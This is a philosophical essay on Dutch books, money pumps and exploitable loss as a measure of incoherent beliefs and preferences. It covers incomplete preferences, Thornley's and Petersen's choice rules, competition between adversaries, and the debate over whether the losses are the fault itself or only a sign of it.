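This is too lenient to replace exploitable loss. An adversary that takes a billion from the agent and then stops has made only a limited profit, so it does not count as exploiting the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the program as impractical and acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The limit on the adversary's computing time can be varied, and they note that a stricter limit would allow agents that run faster but learn less.

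### Not knowing the agent's prices or plans

An adversary who does not know an agent's credences can discover them by offering tiny bets at different prices. If the agent answers consistently, seven offers are enough to locate a credence to within 0.01, since each offer halves the range of possible values. The adversary can then offer larger bets.

The adversary in the total money pump buys and sells goods. To find the best order for its own purchases, it has to know every future price and what the shopper will buy. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an adversary can earn the same average profit per period if it knows only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each bundle.

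Suppose the two sets of prices in the fruit example occur at random, each in half of all weeks, and the shopper always buys more of the more expensive fruit. Every week, the adversary sells her the bundle she wants for 5 and buys the bundle with more of the cheaper fruit for 4. After 100 weeks, it has made a profit of 100. If apples happened to be cheap in 55 of those weeks and pears in 45, it also has 10 more apples and 10 fewer pears than it started with. An adversary with perfect foresight that had to finish with its original stock would have made 90. The typical imbalance grows only with the square root of the number of weeks, so after 10,000 weeks it is about 100 of each fruit, while the profit is 10,000.

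The theorem assumes that prices and purchases follow a stable statistical pattern and that what happens in one period has little bearing on distant periods. A shopper whose habits keep changing would be harder to exploit, and the adversary needs somewhere to store the fruit. Even so, the theorem is a good answer to the complaint that money pumps require an adversary who can see the future, because shops already collect the kind of information the adversary needs.

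### Fees and competitors

A fee of 1% of the stake lowers the adversary's return by exactly 0.01, because neutral/sum divides the guaranteed profit by the total stake. The score is therefore the highest fee at which the adversary could still break even. A 1% fee would be five times the average profit available from the most coherent of Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models, and a twentieth of the average profit available from the least coherent.

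Competition between adversaries can eliminate the agent's loss. If several adversaries want to sell bets to the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, they will undercut each other until the two bets together cost 1, the total the bets pay out. The agent then loses nothing, although its beliefs are as incoherent as before.

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a result of this kind for people whose preferences change over time. Their consumers value a plan by adding up the value of what they consume in each period, but may change the weights they give to different periods and may be wrong about what they will want later. In a competitive equilibrium, none of them makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, although a single seller could exploit them.

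*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example with three days of consumption. The agent always gives each later day half the weight of the present day. On day 1 she therefore wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3, and wrongly expects to still want this on day 2. When day 2 comes, she wants to move some of day 3's consumption to day 2. The table shows what she has for each day.

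| | One adversary | Competing adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single adversary can make offers that the agent only just accepts, leaving her with less consumption on every day. If several adversaries compete for her trades, they have to exchange consumption on one day for the same amount on another, so she ends up with the consumption she started with.

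Her inconsistency can still harm her under competition. If she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, the same competitive trades leave her with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from her and her actual exploitation is zero. But the result is worse than what she started with by her own preferences on day 1, on day 2 and on day 3.

The protection also depends on competition between sellers and on trading costs. Laibson imagines someone who believes that an apple will save his life. He can buy one at the ordinary price, but if he believes that only one farm's apples will work, that farm can charge him a fortune. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible, though only against people who mispredict their own behaviour.

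Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka (2012), in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a credit market in which lenders offer a loan that is cheap if the borrower repays early and expensive if she delays. She expects to repay early, borrows too much, and then delays. Competition drives the lenders' profits to zero, but she still underestimates what the loan will cost her.

In another of their models, sellers with hidden fees can even keep their profits. They would normally compete by offering customers better terms at the start, but very generous terms attract people who take the offer and avoid the fees, which limits how generous sellers can be. Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008) also finds that exploitation can survive in a market. In its model, agents buy a lottery if an earlier buyer had a good experience, and they are exploited through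 speculative trade in a worthless asset.

### An ideal adversary or a realistic one

One reply to these complications is that the adversary is only a device for measuring the agent, so it should have every advantage, leaving the score to depend on the agent alone. That seems right for fees and competitors, which do not affect how coherent the agent's beliefs are. It also seems right for knowledge of the agent's prices and plans, which an adversary can often acquire or do without. A user who wants to know how much an agent will actually lose can subtract the fees and allow for competition afterwards.

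The reply fails for logical knowledge and computing power. Against an all-knowing adversary, the agent that spreads its credence evenly over the ten possible values of a digit of π scores 0.90, while an agent that picked a value at random, became certain of it and happened to be right scores 0. A measure of irrationality should not rate the second agent as more rational than the first, because the second was only lucky.

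The alternative is to limit what the adversary can know and compute. The score then changes when the limits change, even if the agent does not. That is appropriate for measuring exposure, since an agent is in more danger when its adversaries get faster computers. For measuring irrationality, the fairest adversary has no more knowledge or computing time than the agent had, because the agent could have found any inconsistency that such an adversary exploits.

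This choice has drawbacks. It is often unclear what an agent could have worked out, and an agent that can compute very little faces a weak adversary, so its score can't be compared with a more capable agent's. A practical compromise is to report the score at several limits on the adversary. For example, the agent with the three candidates scores 0 against an adversary that can bet on two propositions and 0.17 against one that can bet on three. The agent that is unsure about π scores 0 until the adversary has calculated the digit, and 0.90 afterwards.

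## Agents that escape exploitation without coherent preferences

How much an agent loses depends on how it chooses as well as on what it prefers. The academic with circular preferences loses money to the dean because she considers each offer on its own. An agent with the same preferences may lose nothing if it thinks about later offers, keeps to a plan or refuses to deal. Its score is then zero, although its preferences are no more coherent than hers. Some of these defences fail against an adversary who expects them, and they work much better for incomplete preferences than for circular ones.

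### Looking ahead

The dean's simple pump fails against an academic who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance. She prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she can use backward induction, which means working out her last choice first and reasoning back from there. If she held B, she would pay to get A back, so accepting B would mean ending up with A and $60 poorer. She would rather have C, so she pays $20 for it and refuses every later offer. The dean has not exploited her, because she has bought something she wanted.

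A different order of offers defeats this defence. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) have the adversary ask for payment first. In the academic's case, the offers would be:

1. The dean will leave her alone with contract A for $20.
2. If she refuses to pay, he will exchange A for B.
3. If she refuses B as well, he will exchange A for C.

Accepting any offer ends the dealing, and if she refuses all three, she keeps A without paying. But she knows that she would accept C at the end, because she prefers it to A. If she refused B, she would therefore get C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. If she refused to pay, she would therefore end up with B, and she would rather have A and be $20 poorer. So she pays the dean $20 to stop herself from making the later trades.

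A weakness of earlier pumps against agents with foresight was their assumption that the agent would keep choosing rationally, and expect to, even after making an irrational choice. The new pump avoids this because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealing. The academic needs to trust her own rationality only as long as she has made no mistake.

The dean can charge more by adding offers at the front. Before asking for $20, he could offer her C for $40. She would accept if she prefers C to A by more than the extra $20. Before that he could offer B for $60, and before that he could ask for $80 to leave her with A. Gustafsson extends such a sequence until the agent pays over $1,000,000 for what it could have kept for free. The agent's preferences must then stay circular however much it has to pay. That is unlikely for an academic earning $5,000, but she could still lose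 several times the original $20.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a stricter kind of foresight, in which an agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would reject if it could choose among all the outcomes directly. The academic would never choose "A, but $20 poorer" from a list that included A, so she pays the dean nothing and goes on to accept B.

Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses a lottery. Suppose the academic is about to draw one of the three contracts at random. The dean offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer her, for $40, whichever contract she prefers to the one she drew. She would accept in every case, so refusing would give her the same chance of each contract but leave her $40 poorer, which is worse than paying $20 now. Ahmed's rule doesn't help her, because whether she pays or refuses,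 she ends up with something she would reject in favour of the draw without any payment.

### Keeping to a plan

All these pumps rely on the academic's expectation that she will give in later. If she could resolve to refuse every offer and then do so, she would keep A without paying anything. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice loses its appeal once one spells out how it works. Suppose the academic has refused both to pay and to take B, and the dean now offers her C. She prefers C to A, so to keep to her plan she must choose against her preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the academic made the plan to avoid ending up with B or a bill for $20, and neither can happen any longer.

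She could instead change her preferences so that she no longer wants C. That would protect her, but she would be conceding that something was wrong with her original preferences. Or she could make herself unable to accept, for example by signing a promise with a heavy penalty. Gustafsson points out that this adds an option that the dean's sequence didn't contain. If signing is expensive enough, she will prefer to pay the dean.

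Finally, she might care about sticking to plans, or about not being a money pump, for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that a missed chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost, which should not affect her choice between the remaining options.

These are objections to the academic's rationality, but they don't show that she loses money. If she chooses against her preferences whenever her plan requires it, the dean gets nothing and her exploitable loss is zero. Gustafsson can accept this, because he is defending the axioms as requirements of rationality and thinks the resolute academic is irrational in another way. It is a bigger problem for anyone who measures irrationality by exploitable loss, because she scores zero even though her preferences are still circular.

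The academic also has trouble choosing a plan in the first place, because for every contract there is another that she prefers. Gustafsson considers a rule for such cases that excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some other option Y to X and to every option that she likes less than X. The rule excludes paying $20 for A but permits A, B and C, so she still has to pick one of the three without a reason.

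### Refusing to trade

An agent that never trades cannot lose anything by trading. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) discusses an example Wentworth had used four years earlier, in which an agent won't exchange an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for an anchovy one. Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with this, but he changed his mind.

His reason was that refusal can be wasteful. Suppose the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. It has a mushroom pizza and turns down an anchovy one, so it misses a later chance to exchange anchovy for pepperoni and is left with mushroom. Nobody has taken anything from it, so its exploitable loss is zero. The supermarket shoppers' waste could appear as an adversary's profit because they were willing to buy, but an adversary can't profit from an agent that accepts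 nothing.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. An agent that refuses everything is unexploitable but not opportunistic, and exploitable loss does not distinguish it from an agent that is both. Similarly, an agent that pays nothing for any bet, and sells a bet only for its maximum payout, cannot be made to take a sure loss, whatever it believes.

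### A rule for incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are much easier to defend. Suppose Nora owns a flat by the sea (A) and cannot decide how it compares with a flat in the city (B). Let A-minus be the sea flat with $100 less in her bank account. She prefers A to A-minus. If she were indifferent between the flats, losing $100 would make her prefer B to A-minus. But she has no preference between B and A-minus either. Gustafsson uses this insensitivity to small changes to distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference.

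An adversary offers to exchange Nora's sea flat for the city flat. If she accepts, it offers her the sea flat back for $100. Her preferences allow her to accept both offers, which would leave her with her original flat and $100 poorer, but they don't require her to. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it a poor way to make money, because Nora may stop at the city flat, leaving the adversary with only a swap of one flat for another.

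If Nora tosses a coin each time, she has a one in four chance of losing $100. Her average loss is $25, but her exploitable loss is zero because no loss is guaranteed. The adversary can keep going by offering her a free exchange whenever she has the sea flat and charging $100 for an exchange whenever she has the city flat. She accepts half the offers on average, so a round trip takes an average of four offers, and 400 offers cost her about $10,000. Becoming poorer doesn't protect her, because each choice still involves only the two flats and another $100. Her exploitable loss is still zero, because no finite number of offers makes a loss certain.

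In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never settle for an option worse than one it has already turned down. When Nora exchanges the sea flat for the city flat, she turns down A. Buying the sea flat back for $100 would leave her with A-minus, which is worse than A, so the rule forbids it. She keeps the city flat, and the adversary earns nothing however often it tries. She may still return to the sea flat if the exchange is free.

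Nora never has to act against her preferences to follow this rule, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and she prefers Y to Z. The rule would make her act against that preference only if it excluded Y, which it does only when Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. Nora would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept X.

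The rule prevents losses but not missed gains. Suppose the second offer gave Nora the sea flat and $100 for the city flat. If she refused the first exchange, she would keep the sea flat when she could have had the sea flat and $100. Thornley therefore also gives a wider version, which he calls the Caprice Rule. It treats Nora's incomplete preferences as a set of complete rankings, some favouring the sea flat and others the city flat. It excludes a sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every ranking and better on at least one. She may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Here she must make the first exchange, and can then keep the city flat or trade it for the sea flat and $100.

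Petersen proves in general that an agent following a rule of this kind neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. The agent first excludes every plan that is worse than another plan still open to it. Among the remaining plans, it avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage. It considers the past only when choosing among plans that its current preferences allow, so it never acts against those preferences. Its preferences need not be complete or even fully transitive, but they must not contain a cycle with a strict preference in it.

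Breaking ties this way also avoids a defect in the short rule. Suppose the city flat burns down unexpectedly, and Nora must either pay $100 for the sea flat or have no home. Read literally, the short rule forbids her to pay, because she once turned down the sea flat when it was free. Petersen's rule lets her compare the options she still has.

### Whether coherence theorems exist

Writers on AI often refer to "coherence theorems". The idea, as Wentworth and Lorell put it, is that either a system's behaviour maximises some utility function or the system is throwing away resources. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The results people usually have in mind are about other things.

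| Theorem | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they fit expected utility theory | Any connection with losses |
| De Finetti's | An agent's credences are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it | Any constraint on preferences |
| The complete class theorem | No other policy is at least as good in every situation and better in some if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility, for probabilities that rule out no situation | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which the theorem assumes |

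An agent can avoid sure losses without having coherent preferences. Nora's preferences, for example, violate completeness, so no utility function represents them, yet she can avoid every sure loss and every missed sure gain. Any theorem that derives expected utility theory from avoiding losses therefore needs a further premise that excludes her.

A defender of coherence theorems can answer that Gustafsson supplies such premises. He derives each conclusion from principles he states explicitly, and the whole derivation could be called a theorem. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much depends on the money pump against incomplete preferences. The disagreement is more about whether the theorem's premises are true of a particular agent than about whether a theorem exists.

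### A pump that exploits caution

Gustafsson agrees that the adversary's two offers will not exploit a careful agent, but he thinks that Nora should refuse the first exchange. It would be irrational of her to give up the sea flat and then buy it back for $100. He argues that the mistake must be giving up the flat, because by the time she can buy it back, she can no longer have it for nothing and has no preference between the options that remain. Whether giving it up is a mistake can't depend on what she does afterwards, so she should keep it.

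The adversary exploits this caution with a money pump that forces Nora to pay. Suppose that even $200 would not settle her choice between the flats. The adversary makes up to four offers, and the dealing ends if she accepts one.

1. Nora keeps the sea flat for a fee of $100.
2. She keeps the sea flat for a fee of $200.
3. She exchanges the sea flat for the city flat, free of charge.
4. She exchanges the sea flat for the city flat and pays $100.

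If she refuses every offer, she keeps the sea flat for nothing. At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, since she has no preference between keeping the sea flat and paying $100 for the city flat. At the third offer, she cautiously takes the city flat while it is free, because refusing might lead her to pay for it and can't get her anything she prefers to having it free. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting the city flat for free, and she has no preference between that and paying $200 to keep the sea flat. So she pays $100 at the first offer, because refusing might cost her $200 and can't get her anything she prefers to paying $100.

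Thornley's rule removes the reason for caution. If Nora has refused the city flat when it was free, she won't pay $100 for it. If she has refused to pay $100 for her own flat, she won't pay $200. The short rule doesn't determine her response to the first offer, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. The Caprice Rule does, because refusing all four offers leaves her with the sea flat, which is better on every ranking than having it and $100 less. She ends up with one of the two flats and pays nothing.

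Gustafsson discusses a similar defence, in which an agent keeps to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. He grants that this agent never chooses against its preferences, and that the defence would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to keep to their plans in this way. But he denies that it does. When Nora reaches the fourth offer, she can no longer get the city flat for free. He sees nothing irrational in her paying $100 for it then, since she does not prefer to keep her own flat.

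Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent can follow a rule that it isn't required to follow, and Nora's losses depend on what she actually does. He holds that she should be cautious even if she is certain that she would never pay the $100 at the end. That seems too strong. If she is certain, and right, she risks nothing by refusing the first offer, and only caution costs her money.

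### Acting as if preferences were complete

Another reply is that an agent protected by such a rule no longer has incomplete preferences in any sense that matters. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They imagine ordering a pizza together, where each can veto any exchange. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those.

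Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they agreed to give up both vetoes, they would still have anchovy half the time, but would have pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half, and both would gain. If one offer were more common, they could accept it only some of the time to keep their chance of anchovy the same. Without the vetoes, they act on a single ranking, with pepperoni first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

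Thornley objects that the gain comes from replacing a bad rule, the veto. An agent following the Caprice Rule already accepts anchovy if it knows it can exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. If it doesn't know this, it won't notice that it has missed anything and has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that real agents often plan ahead without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley replies that such an agent can treat the exchange as a lottery. If the agent has a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni later, and would accept it, then taking anchovy now gives it an equal chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. The agent can compare that lottery with keeping mushroom.

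Even so, the Caprice Rule partly supports Wentworth and Lorell's position, because a complete ranking would explain any plan the rule allows in the half-and-half case. The rule excludes only the plan of refusing both exchanges. An agent that accepts both acts as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. One that only trades mushroom for anchovy acts as if it ranked anchovy first, and one that only trades anchovy for pepperoni acts as if it ranked anchovy last.

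The same happens to Nora in the original pump. She acts like someone who prefers the sea if she keeps the sea flat, and like someone who prefers the city if she exchanges it and keeps the city flat. Her behaviour over a longer period reveals more, so the table follows her as she turns down more options under Thornley's short rule.

| What Nora has turned down so far | What she will no longer accept | What she may still choose between |
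|---|---|---|
| The sea flat | The sea flat with a $100 fee | Sea flat, city flat |
| Also the city flat | Also the city flat with a $100 fee | Sea flat, city flat |
| Also the city flat with a $100 bonus | Also the city flat without the bonus | Sea flat, city flat with the bonus |

After turning down the sea flat, she always chooses the city flat over the sea flat with a fee, as if she preferred the city flat. After turning down the bonus, she always chooses the sea flat over the city flat without the bonus. So the rule makes her act on preferences she didn't have at the start. But it never settles the choice between the sea flat and the best city flat she has turned down, so she can take either one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

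Petersen proves a general result of this kind for agents that keep discovering new options. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as sea flats and city flats, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many choices the agent faces, the number of options left open never falls below the number of groups. If no new options appear, the agent can still choose freely among all the options that were acceptable at the start.

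In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the beginning and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, Petersen's agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the start. Petersen's article compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay.

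Wentworth is right that a complete ranking can describe what Nora does once she has a plan and faces only the choices it covers. But Petersen is also right that this ranking doesn't describe what she was willing to do before she chose the plan, or what she would do if she started again. The ranking can therefore be used to predict her next move under the plan, but not to learn her preferences.

### What a zero score can mean

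The following table gives the results of the original two-offer pump, in which the adversary swaps the flats and then charges $100 to swap them back.

| Agent | What it may end up with | Guaranteed loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the sea flat | Sea flat | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers the city flat by more than $100 | City flat | 0 | 0 |
| Has no preference and follows Thornley's rule | Either flat | 0 | 0 |
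| Has no preference and tosses a coin | Either flat, or the sea flat with $100 less | 0 | $25 |

Measuring the average loss instead of the guaranteed loss would identify the agent that tosses a coin, but it would not distinguish Nora, when she follows the rule, from the two agents with complete preferences. That would require giving her the same choice several times and varying the money. If she sometimes takes one flat and sometimes the other, and adding a $100 bonus to either does not make her choose that flat every time, her preferences are probably incomplete, although careless choices could look much the same.

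De Finetti's theorem avoids this ambiguity by requiring the agent to accept every bet at its posted prices. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has to buy both bets. If it could refuse the second bet after buying the first, it could avoid the sure loss without changing either credence. Exploitable loss therefore measures the combined effect of an agent's beliefs or preferences and the way it responds to offers. A score of zero doesn't show whether the agent has coherent preferences or only a careful rule of choice.

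## Whether the loss is the fault or only a sign of it

An agent with circular preferences loses nothing if it refuses every trade. Whether that makes it any more rational than an agent that trades and loses depends on why a guaranteed loss counts against an agent. On the practical reading, incoherence is bad because it costs money. On the diagnostic reading, the loss only reveals an inconsistency in how the agent values things, and that inconsistency would be a fault even if nobody ever bet.

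Supporters of either reading can cite the same few lines of Ramsey's. He wrote that someone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability would choose inconsistently, depending on how his options were described, and he called this absurd. He then added that a cunning bettor could make a book against such a person and win money from him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brevity of this second remark has caused considerable debate about what Ramsey meant to show.

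Skyrms, in *Coherence*, thinks the first remark is the important one. He imagines a bookmaker who will trade at one ounce of gold a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins a race, and at the same price a similar contract on Molly. But the bookmaker prices a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins at four ounces. An adversary can buy the two separate contracts from him for two ounces, sell him the third for four, and keep the difference. The two contracts together pay exactly what the third does, so the bookmaker values the same thing at two ounces under one description and four under another. Skyrms considers this inconsistency the defect, and the adversary a "dramatic device" for making it visible.

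### Sure gains and profitable incoherence

The practical reading has to explain why a merely possible loss matters, as Hájek's comparison with a death in Venice was meant to show. Hájek also points out that prices that permit a sure loss permit a sure gain. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain considers 0.60 a fair price for buying or selling each bet. If it sells both, it receives 1.20, pays out 1, and gains 0.20 whatever the weather. Any Dutch book can be turned into a sure gain for the agent by reversing every purchase and sale. A coherent agent that bets at exactly its own prices can never make a sure gain. So if possible sure losses are a reason to become coherent, possible sure gains seem to be an equally good reason to stay incoherent.

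Most adversaries probably do want to make money and will choose the side on which the agent loses. But that is a claim about the agent's adversaries, and coherence was supposed to be a requirement on the agent's beliefs.

A better reply is to count the bets that an agent considers favourable as well as those it considers exactly fair. Whoever gives the incoherent agent its sure gain has to buy each bet from it for 0.60. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly sell both bets at that price, and would also gain 0.20. An agent can therefore become coherent and avoid the sure losses without having to give up the sure gains. However, a coherent agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain would refuse to sell the bet on rain for 0.60 if it considered that bet alone, so it makes the gain only if it considers the two bets together.

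The reply also assumes that the agent would receive the same offers whatever prices it posted. Skyrms describes a case where this assumption fails. A bookmaker knows that he will face only one bettor, who for some reason runs every Dutch book in reverse and so pays the bookmaker instead of collecting from him. The results on a pair of unit bets would be as follows.

| Prices posted for rain and no rain | Neutral/sum score | Bookmaker's sure gain |
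|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The more incoherent the bookmaker's prices, the more he earns. Skyrms calls this case extreme and absurd, but adds that there are less trivial ones, in which the bookmaker knows something about how his customers tend to bet. Real bookmakers do something similar. They routinely quote prices that add up to more than 1, and stay safe by selling bets without offering to buy them back at the same price.

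A bookmaker can post a price of 0.6 on each of two outcomes while his credence in each is 0.5, and Skyrms himself concludes that the best prices may differ widely from the bookmaker's real degrees of belief. The main problem for the practical reading is that an argument from profit is about which prices to post, and it applies to beliefs only if beliefs and prices have to match.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* casts doubt on whether any link between credences and betting can support the argument that exploitable losses show credences to be irrational. If credences always made people bet at the matching prices, the credences could be blamed for the losses, but people often decline such bets. A looser link is more plausible, but then the losses are not clearly the fault of the credences.

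Even if incoherent credences reliably lost people money, that might be the wrong kind of reason to call them irrational. Hájek retells an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which the Bayesian Thought Police torture anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. Everyone would then have an excellent reason to be coherent, but the torture would not show that incoherent beliefs are defective as beliefs.

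### Where the fault lies

The diagnostic reading avoids these problems because it needs no adversary, but its defenders must explain what the loss is a sign of. For Skyrms, it is a sign of inconsistent valuations. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that the fault is in the agent's beliefs rather than its valuations. A being with beliefs about the world but no preferences would never value a bet, yet something would be wrong with its beliefs if it were more confident of rain than of "rain or snow".

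Ramsey and de Finetti could answer that credences simply are preferences among bets. Christensen thinks this definition undermines itself. Anyone who criticises incoherence must admit that a person can strongly believe it will rain without believing strongly enough that it will rain or snow. If a belief can fail to bring the right further beliefs with it, it can presumably also fail to bring the right preferences.

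He proposes a looser connection. A credence of two thirds in rain "sanctions as fair" a bet on rain at two to one, other things being equal, whether or not the person wants to bet. If someone can work out by reasoning alone how to exploit a set of odds for a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that sanction them. Hájek notes that one can rationally be less than certain that water is H₂O, although a bet against it could never win. Discovering that loss takes chemistry as well as reasoning, so it is not a sign of a fault within the person's beliefs.

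Christensen doesn't regard this as a conclusive proof. Hájek reports Susan Vineberg's objection that the phrase "sanctions as fair" is vague and that the ways of making it precise reintroduce preferences.

### The package principle

Both readings usually rely on the package principle, the assumption that the value of a collection of bets is the sum of their individual values. Without it, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can defend itself by saying that it would pay 0.60 for either bet alone but only 1 for the pair, because the pair is certain to pay 1. No adversary can then sell it both bets for 1.20.

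Critics such as Frederic Schick say that the principle assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. When two propositions exclude each other, a pair of bets, one on each, pays the same as a single bet that one or the other is true. If the pair's price must be the sum of the two prices, as the principle requires, then the credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of the two credences. This is de Finetti's third condition, and nearly all of it comes from the principle.

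The principle also fails for many real bets. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is confident enough to bet that Labour will win an election and to bet that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes the second less attractive. Excluding such cases doesn't help, because an agent might be incoherent only about propositions of this kind.

Skyrms replies that these examples combine goods, whereas the argument only needs to add numbers. A quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid, but that doesn't refute arithmetic. He therefore lets the bets pay in utility and defines their combination as the arrangement whose payoff in each outcome is the sum of the separate payoffs. One bet's payoff then can't change the value of another's. He still has to assume that the agent values the combination at the sum of the values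 of the separate bets. For anyone who doubts this, he has another argument that doesn't add the prices of bets.

Suppose the agent doesn't care about the weather for its own sake, and somebody offers it this gamble on the weather and a fair coin.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin decides which of two bets an agent gets. Heads gives it a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and tails gives it a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. The agent values each bet at 0.60. If it considers the coin first, it gets a bet worth 0.60 however the coin lands, so the gamble is worth 0.60. If it considers the weather first, it has an even chance of winning 1 whether or not it rains, so the gamble is worth 0.50. The agent has given the same gamble two different values, even though nobody has sold it both bets as a package.

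To resist this argument, a critic would have to deny that a gamble is worth 0.60 when every result of the coin toss gives the agent something worth 0.60. That is much harder to deny than the package principle. But this argument, the most convincing form of the diagnostic reading, no longer depends on the sure loss in a Dutch book. It rests on assumptions about preference that belong to expected utility theory, as Skyrms recognises.

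### A couple with a joint account

A sure loss can also occur where there is no fault. Christensen's example is a married couple who disagree. Suppose the wife has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the husband has 0.4 and 0.6, and they share a bank account. An adversary sells her a bet on rain for 0.60 and him a bet on no rain for 0.60. They pay 1.20 from the account and get back 1 whether or not it rains. They lose 0.20, as the single agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 does, yet each of them is coherent and neither has to be irrational.

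*Should we agree?* (2022) observes that a betting argument has the same structure whether it requires one person to give equal credence to two logically equivalent propositions or two people to give equal credence to one proposition. If the loss counts against the single agent's rationality but not the couple's, the difference must come from something other than the loss, presumably the idea that one person's beliefs at one time ought to fit together.

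Christensen used the couple to criticise arguments about beliefs at different times. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, repeats the numbers of one of his examples, which might go as follows. A woman remembers locking her door. She thinks there is a one in five chance that by tomorrow her memory will have faded, leaving her at most 50% confident that she locked it. Her credence now that she locked it, supposing that the memory does fade, is three quarters. The adversary makes up to three trades:

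1. Today it sells her, for 1, a bet that pays 5 if her memory fades.
2. Today it also sells her, for 15, a bet that pays 20 if she locked the door, with a refund if her memory doesn't fade.
3. If her memory has faded, it buys the second bet back tomorrow for 10.

If her memory lasts, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. If it fades, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. She loses 1 either way, although it is sensible to expect one's memory to fade and to trust it less when it has. She and her later self share their money but hold different opinions, as the husband and wife do.

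### Disunity

Rabinowicz's explanation covers all these cases. An agent that can do the logic and arithmetic, and prefers to be better off, can be exploited only if it decides on each offer separately. If the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 considered both bets together, it would see that buying both would lose it 0.20, and it would turn the pair down. It might still buy one of them. Skyrms had earlier suggested that such an agent must be logically confused. Rabinowicz rejects this because the value of two things together often differs from the sum of their separate values. For example, a knife and a fork together are more useful than two knives, although a knife alone is more useful than a fork alone.

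Some mistakes take only one bet to exploit, such as a credence of 0.9 in a tautology. An agent with this credence that sells a bet for 0.90 loses 0.10 if the bet pays 1 when the tautology is true. Unlike a loss that takes several bets, this one can't result from considering each bet separately. The agent has either failed to recognise the tautology or doesn't mind losing money.

On this view, a Dutch book or a money pump supports only the advice to be coherent if you make decisions one at a time. How good that advice is depends on how hard it is to make the decisions together. Rabinowicz thinks this is easy when bets are offered at the same moment, since an agent would ignore the other bets only if artificially restricted, and much harder when offers are spread over time. He concludes that the classic Dutch book is a weaker argument than related ones that rely on offers made over time.

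That underrates the classic argument for some agents. A bank with two trading desks may well buy something at one desk and sell it for less at the other. A language model that answers in separate conversations can't consider the bets together, and Andrews and Sarkar, and Filbry and colleagues, found most of the incoherence in separate conversations. Considering bets separately is part of how such agents work.

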